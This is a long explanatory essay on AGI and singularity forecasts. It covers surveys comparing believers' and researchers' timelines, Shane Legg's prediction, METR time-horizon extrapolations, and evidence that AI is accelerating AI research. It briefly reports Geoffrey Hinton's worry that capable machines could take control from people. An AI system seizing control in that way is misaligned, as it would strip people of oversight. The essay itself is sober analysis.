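The two beliefs can also reinforce each other. Someone might bring their AGI date forward because the singularity seems close, and then find the singularity more plausible because AGI now seems close. Their confidence in both would grow without any new evidence about AI. To avoid this, they would have to remember which of the two beliefs they originally had reasons for.

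## Do believers expect AGI sooner?

People who believe in the singularity probably expect AGI sooner than others who think about AI, but the evidence is thin. None of the best-known surveys compares when believers and doubters expect AGI. The available evidence comes from groups with more or fewer believers, and from the histories of a few individuals.

### AGI enthusiasts and highly cited researchers

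The best group comparison is in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), because they sent the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The first group had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford. "AGI" was then mainly the label of a small minority who wanted AI research to aim directly at general intelligence. The second group was the 100 most cited living authors in AI. The third had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and many of them were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The fourth was made up of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence.

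The questionnaire asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. It then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of such a machine existing, and within thirty. It did not use the words "AGI" or "singularity". The table gives each group's median answers.

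| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Far beyond humans within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |

The last column is a rough stand-in for belief in a singularity. The AGI enthusiasts were by far the most confident that superintelligence would follow, and they expected human-level AI eight to ten years earlier than the other groups did. But there are only four groups, and the people in a group who expected superintelligence weren't necessarily the ones who gave early dates.

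The ten-year gap between the enthusiasts and the most cited authors is also uncertain. It shrinks to two years for a 10% chance and five for a 90% chance. The groups' average dates for a 50% chance were almost identical, at 2073 and 2072. Averages are a poor guide because the form accepted any year up to 5000, so a few extreme answers could move them by decades. Still, 29 replies are too few to estimate a median precisely.

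Headlines about this survey usually present the overall median, 2040, as the opinion of experts. The AGI enthusiasts supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and no other group had a median earlier than 2048.

People who found the questions silly may not have replied. The response rate was 65% among the AGI enthusiasts, 29% among the most cited authors and 10% among the Greek researchers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. Two came from highly cited authors, who gave earlier dates than their group typically did. That counts slightly against the worry, but three answers are too few to settle it.

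Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, and 37% included faster computing hardware. If Kurzweil's kind of faith in hardware leads people to expect human-level AI sooner, the respondents who chose hardware should have given earlier dates than the others. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Choosing hardware from a list is a weak measure of belief in Kurzweil's law, but it is the only direct check in the survey.

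Earlier polls suggest a much wider split. At an AGI conference in 2009, 21 attendees gave median dates of 2040 for AI passing the Turing test and 2045 for AI doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. In 2006, many of the field's best-known figures attended a Dartmouth College conference celebrating fifty years of AI research. Of the 123 people who voted there on when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said it would take more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a stricter test than either of those in the 2009 poll, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

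### The LessWrong surveys

LessWrong is an online forum about rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Not all of its users believe in the singularity, but most have encountered the argument for an intelligence explosion. Since the beginning, the site's surveys have asked users what year they expect the singularity to occur.

The date people give depends partly on how the question is worded. The version in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* asked people to assume that a singularity would happen and to give the year it was equally likely to come before or after. Anyone who thought a singularity too unlikely to consider could leave the answer blank. Someone who gave it only a 30% chance of ever happening could therefore still answer "2050". Earlier versions were less clear, and at least one respondent to the 2011 survey instead added up the probability year by year until it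 reached 50%, which gives a later date. For someone who thinks there's a 60% chance of a singularity, the first method stops when the running total reaches 30% and the second when it reaches 50%.

The organizer of the 2011 survey also checked for anchoring, where people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. An earlier question had mentioned the year 2100. He reordered the questions after 104 responses, and the dates respondents gave didn't change significantly.

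The table compares the LessWrong medians with the dates by which machine-learning researchers, surveyed because they had published at leading conferences, gave human-level AI a 50% chance. The surveys defined human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except in 2019, when they defined it as machines that can do every or almost every task that people can do.

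| Survey year | LessWrong users: singularity | Researchers: human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2067 | |
| 2011 | 2080 | |
| 2016 | 2080 | 2061 |
| 2019 | | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2043 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2040 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2040 | |

In 2016, LessWrong users put the singularity nineteen years after the date researchers gave for human-level AI, which is no evidence that they expected AGI early. By 2022 they put it sixteen years before the researchers' date. Nearly all of them presumably thought AGI would come before the singularity, so their AGI dates must have been even earlier. This is probably the best survey evidence that people who take the singularity seriously expect AGI sooner, but it goes back only a few years.

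The shift also shows that believing in the singularity does little to determine when people expect it. The idea was just as familiar on LessWrong in 2016 as in 2022, yet the median predicted date moved 37 years closer. Improvements in AI are the obvious explanation, though the respondents had changed too. The 2016 survey had 3,083 respondents, while *2022 Survey Results* had 186, of whom 135 gave a year for the singularity.

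The 2023 survey added a question about when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do now, which is closer to AGI than the singularity is. The median answer was 2030, ten years earlier than for the singularity. Excluding people who answered that AI could already do this didn't change the median.

### What machine-learning researchers expect

Researchers' forecasts hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. The table's dates for those two years come from *2022 AI expert survey results*, and both are about four decades away. The forecast then moved twelve years closer between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Most of the change in LessWrong users' forecasts had already happened by then. They may have noticed AI's progress sooner or been less cautious about extrapolating from it.

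*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports how some of the researchers who answered the 2016 survey had changed their forecasts by 2019. Their date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant, but the date had not become earlier during three years of rapid progress. Forecasts for several nearer milestones did become earlier.

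In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers what would happen after human-level AI arrived. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Respondents also assessed a version of the intelligence-explosion argument in which progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years, and half gave it at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

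These researchers were therefore fairly open to something like a singularity, but they did not expect the AI that would cause it until about 2061. Chalmers held both views in 2010. If accepting the feedback loop were enough to make people expect AGI soon, the researchers should have given much earlier dates.

### Differences in wording

The wording of a question can change the answer by more than any difference between these groups. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. But the median forecast gave a 50% chance of the first within 40 years and of the second within 90 years. Researchers also thought it would take 50 years to automate their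 own job, ten years longer than for machines to outdo people at every task.

In the 2023 survey, the corresponding dates were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. Citing 2116 as the year experts expect AGI would be about as justified as citing 2047.

Forecasts also depend on whether researchers have to name a year or a probability. In 2016, researchers who had to name the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing typically chose one 40 years away. Those who had to estimate the probability of it existing within 40 years typically said 30%. In 2022, the 50% point was 29 years away when researchers named years and 46 years away when they gave probabilities.

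The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect in a 2023 survey on human extinction. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was about 1 in 15 million.

These effects make comparisons between different surveys unreliable. LessWrong's estimate of 2030 is seventeen years earlier than the researchers' 2047, but the LessWrong question covered only intellectual tasks, while the researchers also had to consider physical work and cost. Müller and Bostrom's comparison is much smaller, but all four of their groups answered the same questions.

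AI Impacts' *Some survey results* noted that the 2016 dates were later than those in comparable earlier surveys. The definition had changed, and the earlier surveys had relied more on AGI enthusiasts, so it's unclear how much researchers' expectations had shifted.

### Both beliefs in the same people

*Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a late 2025 post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), asked readers for both dates, using LessWrong's wording for the AGI question. The medians were 2035 for AGI and 2038.5 for the singularity, compared with 2030 and 2040 on LessWrong in 2023. The effective altruists expected the singularity slightly sooner but AGI five years later. If expecting an early singularity simply led people to expect early AGI, they would have given the earlier date for both.

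The post doesn't give the number of voters, and its author suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to take part and had shorter timelines. One reader objected to the whole exercise, saying he had used a random number generator to pick a year, got 2158 and then 2083, and had no idea how to choose between them. A median date leaves out people who feel the same way and don't vote.

Respondents also predicted when the world would "get crazy", for example through mass unemployment or political unrest. Based on the group medians, they expected this about a year after AGI, but when the author compared each person's two answers, the gap was about three years. He didn't publish the gap between each person's answers for AGI and the singularity.

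None of these surveys reports a correlation between belief in the singularity and predicted AGI dates. Correlating predicted singularity dates with predicted AGI dates wouldn't be a good test of whether the belief affects AGI predictions. If everyone expected the singularity exactly five years after AGI, the two dates would correlate perfectly, even if nobody's belief in the singularity had influenced their AGI date.

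A better test would compare people's AGI dates with how likely they think an intelligence explosion is once AGI exists, since that probability doesn't depend on the date. Müller and Bostrom asked for both and put the anonymous answers online, so anyone could calculate the correlation for their 170 replies. The correlation still wouldn't show which belief came first. That would require asking the same people repeatedly over the years and checking whether those who became convinced of the singularity then shortened their timelines.

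The newest large survey doesn't show whether believers expect AGI sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, follows computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry, among others, over time. On average, they gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer, and 28% to a "slow" one, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The panel could eventually show how people's views change together, but these questions don't separate adherents from everyone else. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes also had to choose it, because the scenarios had to cover every possibility.

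We can't judge whose AGI dates are better from forecasters' short-term records, either. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who volunteered for a 2025 forecasting survey had fairly short timelines. As a group, they were about right on AI test scores for that year, but they expected too little revenue growth and too much public attention. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 researchers' forecasts for 32 nearer milestones and judged them "just right" overall. People whose AGI dates differ by decades can apparently predict the next few years of AI about equally well.

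### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) in 2010, is the clearest documented case of someone who arrived at an early date for AGI through Kurzweil's work. He read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2000. At about that time he worked for the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and he later suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to him. Legg went on to write a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines under Hutter.

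In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg said the book convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that improve with more of both would therefore become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Better algorithms would in turn make computing and data more valuable and attract more investment. He calculated that by the 2020s it should be possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and thought this would begin to make AGI possible.

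Legg's argument is better than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain scans, whereas Legg expected people to find it because growing computing power and data would make it worth finding, which is much closer to what happened. Legg may have tidied up his reasoning in hindsight, since in a 2009 blog post he gave more weight to what neuroscientists were learning about the brain's methods. But his early date didn't come from hindsight, because he wrote in the same post that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025.

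He also published a probability curve. Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* reports that the curve's most likely date was about 2025 and its average about 2028. At the end of 2011 Legg repeated the forecast unchanged, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had mostly learned for itself. Nothing clearly fitted that description by the end of 2019, but DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022.

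People usually summarize Legg's forecast as a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, but his original curve was slightly more optimistic. It was log-normal, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. The median of such a curve, measured in years from its starting point, is:

median = (most likely value)^(1/3) × (average)^(2/3)

The most likely date was 13 years after the end of 2011, and the average was 16 years after. This puts the median at 14.9 years, or about the end of 2026.

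In October 2023 Legg told Patel that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. *Shane Legg's Vision* (Losey, 2023) treats this as a reaffirmation of his old prediction. The 2011 curve supports that reading, since it gives about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 once we rule out the years that had already passed without it.

Legg gave the same 50% odds in late 2025, in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. By then his old curve, adjusted in the same way, gave only about 35%, because two more years had passed. He must have seen the progress in those years as a sign that AGI was closer than the curve implied.

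Legg had also become more specific about what he was predicting. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that the 2028 date is for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. Full AGI, which would include creating new scientific theories and symphonies, would come three to six years later. Whether his forecast has slipped depends on which of these he meant by "human-level" in 2011.

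Legg's history shows that Kurzweil's ideas can lead a capable researcher to predict an early date for AGI, and that the prediction can hold up well. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed the most cited authors in 2013, the median date they gave was more than twenty years later than Legg's. But we know about Legg because he became famous and his forecast now looks good. Many other people read the same book, and nobody has counted how many of them made forecasts that failed, or made none.

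### Histories that run the other way

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, shortened his timeline independently of Kurzweil. In May 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He soon began to speak of five to twenty years. He changed his mind because of the ability of the latest language models and the idea that many copies of a digital network can share whatever each of them learns. He now worries that such machines could take control from people, which brings him close to some adherents' views.

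Goertzel, who helped start the AGI conferences whose attendees Müller and Bostrom surveyed, has believed in the singularity for decades, and his dates have moved later. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". That pointed to 2016, though the title made the date conditional on great effort, and he could fairly say that the effort was not made. In early 2024 he said that human-level AGI was probably three to eight years away, or between 2027 and 2032.

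## What today's AGI forecasts share with Kurzweil's method

Most of the AGI forecasts people argued about in 2026 don't mention the Law of Accelerating Returns, but they still follow the outline of Kurzweil's calculation. The forecaster finds something that has grown steadily, decides what level of it AGI requires, and extends the trend to that level. However, forecasters now measure different things, and most no longer use the brain to set the level. They also state their uncertainty and give different reasons for expecting the trend to continue.

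### Brain estimates with probabilities

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy links today's AGI forecasts to Kurzweil's method. She wrote it to forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Like Kurzweil, she compared the brain's computing power with trends in computing. But Kurzweil estimated only the computing needed to run a mind, while Cotra estimated how much developers would need to train one.

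Cotra's lowest estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI started from a human upbringing. A brain that performs 10^15 calculations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 in total. Her highest estimate, about 10^41, counted the calculations performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She divided her probability among these two figures and several in between. She then projected how much computing developers could afford each year, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was roughly the chance that developers could afford the necessary computation by then. Her median estimate for its arrival was about 2050.

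Kurzweil argued that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date by only a few years. That argument doesn't hold for a range as wide as 10^24 to 10^41, which spans about 56 doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.2 years, cheaper chips alone would take about 124 years to get from the low end to the high end.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. By then, developers had trained the first models with more than 10^24 calculations, and nothing transformative had followed. This counts against her lowest estimate of the computation required, though she had given it little weight. Yudkowsky's 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works" was largely a reply to her report. Adding probabilities to a brain-based estimate doesn't answer his objection.

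### Timing people instead of counting neurons

Forecasters can also measure what AI can do instead of comparing computers with the brain. The most influential measure comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which this chance is 50%. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

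The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI models usually finish much faster than people. A model doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

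Task length is a much better metric than the price of computing because it at least measures ability. But its growth rate is less certain than it first appeared. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Either progress has sped up or the newer tasks happen to suit newer models, and METR thinks the change of tasks made some difference.

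Another problem with the scale is that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, as Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up. It can't explain all of it, because the horizon then grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days.

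By 2026 the tasks were also becoming too easy. Only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, describes how this affected her January forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. She concluded that her forecast was much too low, but the interval is so wide that the model could already have passed 24 hours. In May, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

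### From a trend to a date

A worked example shows how much a date depends on the choices behind it. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, is a reasonable starting point because METR could still measure it fairly well. If H is its horizon of 320 minutes, T is the task length that counts as AGI and D is the doubling time, the wait is:

wait = D × log2(T/H)

This formula has the same form as the one for how an error in the brain estimate shifts Kurzweil's dates. The table gives the month in which the best AI would reach each task length, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

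| Task length required | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | July 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
| One year | June 2030 | December 2028 | December 2027 |
| Three years | May 2031 | July 2029 | May 2028 |
| A hundred years | January 2034 | May 2031 | August 2029 |

All the dates come from the same measurements, yet they differ by up to seven years. The doubling time matters most for longer tasks. If AGI means AI that can do a year's work, the choice among the three trends changes the date by two and a half years.

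Other choices matter less, but their effects add up. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a difference of nine months at the middle doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, reanalyzed the human times and found that the doubling time hardly changed, but that a consistent error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or another five months. GPT-5's horizon falls from over two hours to about 25 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time, so requiring that reliability adds nearly eleven months to a forecast.

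The trend might also be faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a year of work in January 2028, eleven months earlier than in the table, and a hundred years of work in October 2028. Under this hyperbolic growth, the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did, but slight curvature would be hard to detect in so few models.

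### Where AGI is on the scale

Kurzweil had a reason for his threshold, since the human brain is an example of general intelligence. It's much less clear why a one-year task, or a task of any other length, should mark AGI. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire, not of someone who already knows the project.

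Extrapolating the Epoch Capabilities Index shows the same problem more clearly. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and reached a record 174 in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, the index would reach 200 in September 2028. But nobody knows what a model with a score of 200 could do, so the projection doesn't tell us when to expect AGI.

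Epoch AI also tested the best models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts with what OpenAI and Google say about AI's performance on their own research work. Naam converted index scores into the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability. These tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so using OpenAI's in-house figure instead would delay every date by 1.8 years if that figure were growing at the middle rate in the table. Naam found that it was growing more slowly, which would delay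 the dates further.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, originally based its model on time horizons. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The date moved partly because the horizon had grown faster and partly because the group now judged a one-year horizon to be enough, instead of three years. On the middle trend in the table, the lower requirement alone moves the date seven months earlier.

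By August the group had lost confidence in the threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. This gives a more natural threshold because it measures progress towards AI doing the work of building AI, which is what they want to forecast.

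### Does AI already speed up AI research?

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

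The estimate warrants caution because other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Overall, METR judged that a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 wouldn't be surprising.

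If the estimate that the pace of AI progress has doubled is right, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress comes from both better software and more computing power. If software used to account for half of progress and the growth of computing power hasn't changed, software progress must become three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if software accounted for two-thirds.

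Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' work and experiments contribute equally, so tripling software progress takes nine times as much work, though she allows for a range of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she puts the current speed-up at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelve times.

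These numbers agree well, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI is much better now, and people would be less likely to imagine a tenfold gain, but a self-reported twelvefold gain could still be far from the truth.

Controlled tests avoid this problem, though so far they are small. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from the newer model alone. The study covered only one task, and its result was easy to measure.

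Speeding up AI research is far from fully automating it. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely.

The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up at least some AI research considerably. The claim that overall progress is twice as fast is much less certain because it depends on one company's data.

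### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project treated METR's report as very important news and published revised timelines five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario.

Their main forecast is when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which roughly means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human ones and no AI. Everyone who wrote the update now expects this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline among them, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Such AI would satisfy almost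 any definition of AGI.

They reached these dates in several ways. One method estimates AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to work on, and extends its recent growth in a straight line. This gives July or September 2027 without assuming further acceleration. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating the speed-ups that researchers report gives mid-2028. The group also took its older, more detailed model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates were later.

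The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress has been unusually fast, or if METR has overestimated it, several of the forecast dates will be too early for the same reason.

Keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 also treats that estimate as a fact. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Suppose METR's evidence is ten times as likely if the speed-up has happened as if it hasn't. Someone who started at 4% should then put the probability at only about 29%. The forecasters may be right to go higher, because the fault could lie in the model and not the estimate. But in that case it's odd to trust the same model's forecast of what comes next.

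Kurzweil has kept 2029 and 2045 through decades of evidence. The AI Futures Project gives probabilities, publishes its methods, moves its dates in both directions and admits that its November modeling was hasty and might contain errors. This makes its forecasts easier to correct than his. But if METR is right, the project's August probability distribution was still far too narrow, and a distribution produced by a model can't include the chance that the model leaves out something important.

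### The case against a short wait

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept much of what these forecasters say about recent progress and reject their conclusion. They call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and they think the gap between AI's performance on these and on open-ended tasks is growing.

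There is a good technical reason to expect such a gap. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is rewarded for successful attempts. This works well in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers immediately. It works much less well when success can't be defined exactly or takes years to judge. Choosing a new research direction has both problems. If AI improves mainly on tasks where success is easy to check, a trend measured on those tasks could continue for years without AI gaining the abilities that AGI needs.

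Kapoor and colleagues tested this by asking leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. METR's newest results are similar. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its employees found none of them useful. Designing such tests is an ordinary part of AI research, so this result bears directly on the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

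The second part of their argument is about what happens once AI is capable. Kapoor and colleagues think that people and organizations, more than AI's abilities, will set the pace of its effects. A new drug, for example, would still have to go through clinical trials that take years, even though enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure most diseases quickly. They don't treat these obstacles as permanent, and they want to know whether drug testing could safely become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a longer argument of this kind in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

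Slow institutions would delay or prevent the singularity, but a company could still build AGI in 2028, even if the rest of the world were slow to adopt its products. Only the argument about open-ended tasks gives a reason to expect AGI itself to be late.

That argument is good, but it has weaknesses. Much of AI research is checkable, since researchers can measure whether a new method trains a better model for the same money. If AI automates that part, it could speed up the search for methods that work on open-ended tasks. A failure by the models of 2026 is also weak evidence about those of 2028, as Cotra's overtaken forecast shows. The most useful evidence would be a trend on open-ended tasks, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure by repeating their tests. There are still too few results to say how fast that gap is opening or closing.

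### What the forecasts still take from Kurzweil

People can now argue for AGI within a few years without accepting anything Kurzweil wrote about evolution, paradigms, chip prices or brain scans. They can start from what AI models did last year and how fast the models were improving. This is a much shorter extrapolation than the one Kurzweil made in 1999, which covered thirty years.

The extrapolation is less modest when measured in doublings. At one doubling every 196 days, the time horizon doubled about 12.6 times between early 2019 and the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Reaching a year of work would take another 8.6 doublings. The forecaster is therefore extending the trend by about two-thirds of its recorded length, into a range where METR has hardly any tasks. METR uses an exponential because it fits the past data well and the trend shows no sign of slowing. That is reasonable, but a good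 fit doesn't explain why growth should continue.

Today's AGI forecasts also share Kurzweil's assumption about resources. Most of the recent growth in training computation came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer, and two more years at the same rate would require another twelvefold increase in chips and running time. Investors might pay for that, but they couldn't fund growth at that rate for long, so a forecast for 2035 would need some other source of growth.

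The most important idea the forecasts share with Kurzweil is the central claim of his law, that better tools speed up the making of still better tools enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. Kurzweil assumed this, while the new forecasters try to measure it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic. Searching for particular obstacles is much better than relying on a general law that obstacles are always overcome, even if outsiders can't see most of what METR found.

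Even the forecasts that assume no further acceleration depend on this feedback. Cotra points out that each discovery makes the next one harder, and companies can't hire people fast enough to compensate at the new pace. AI therefore has to make researchers more and more productive just to keep progress at twice its old rate. If its help stopped growing, progress would slow down and the straight-line trend to 2027 would not hold.

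## Is the belief a faith, and does it fulfil itself?

Critics often mock belief in the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that Christ will take the faithful up to heaven. The joke implies that the belief resembles a religion, that people hold it for comfort, and that no evidence could refute it. Even if all three claims were true, AGI could still be near, partly because people who expect it soon may be helping to bring it about.

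### The likeness to religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books on AI and robotics. In these books, people feel alienated because their bodies limit them. The new world is a virtual one, shared with intelligent machines. People enter it by copying their minds into computers, and they become immortal because the copies can be copied again.

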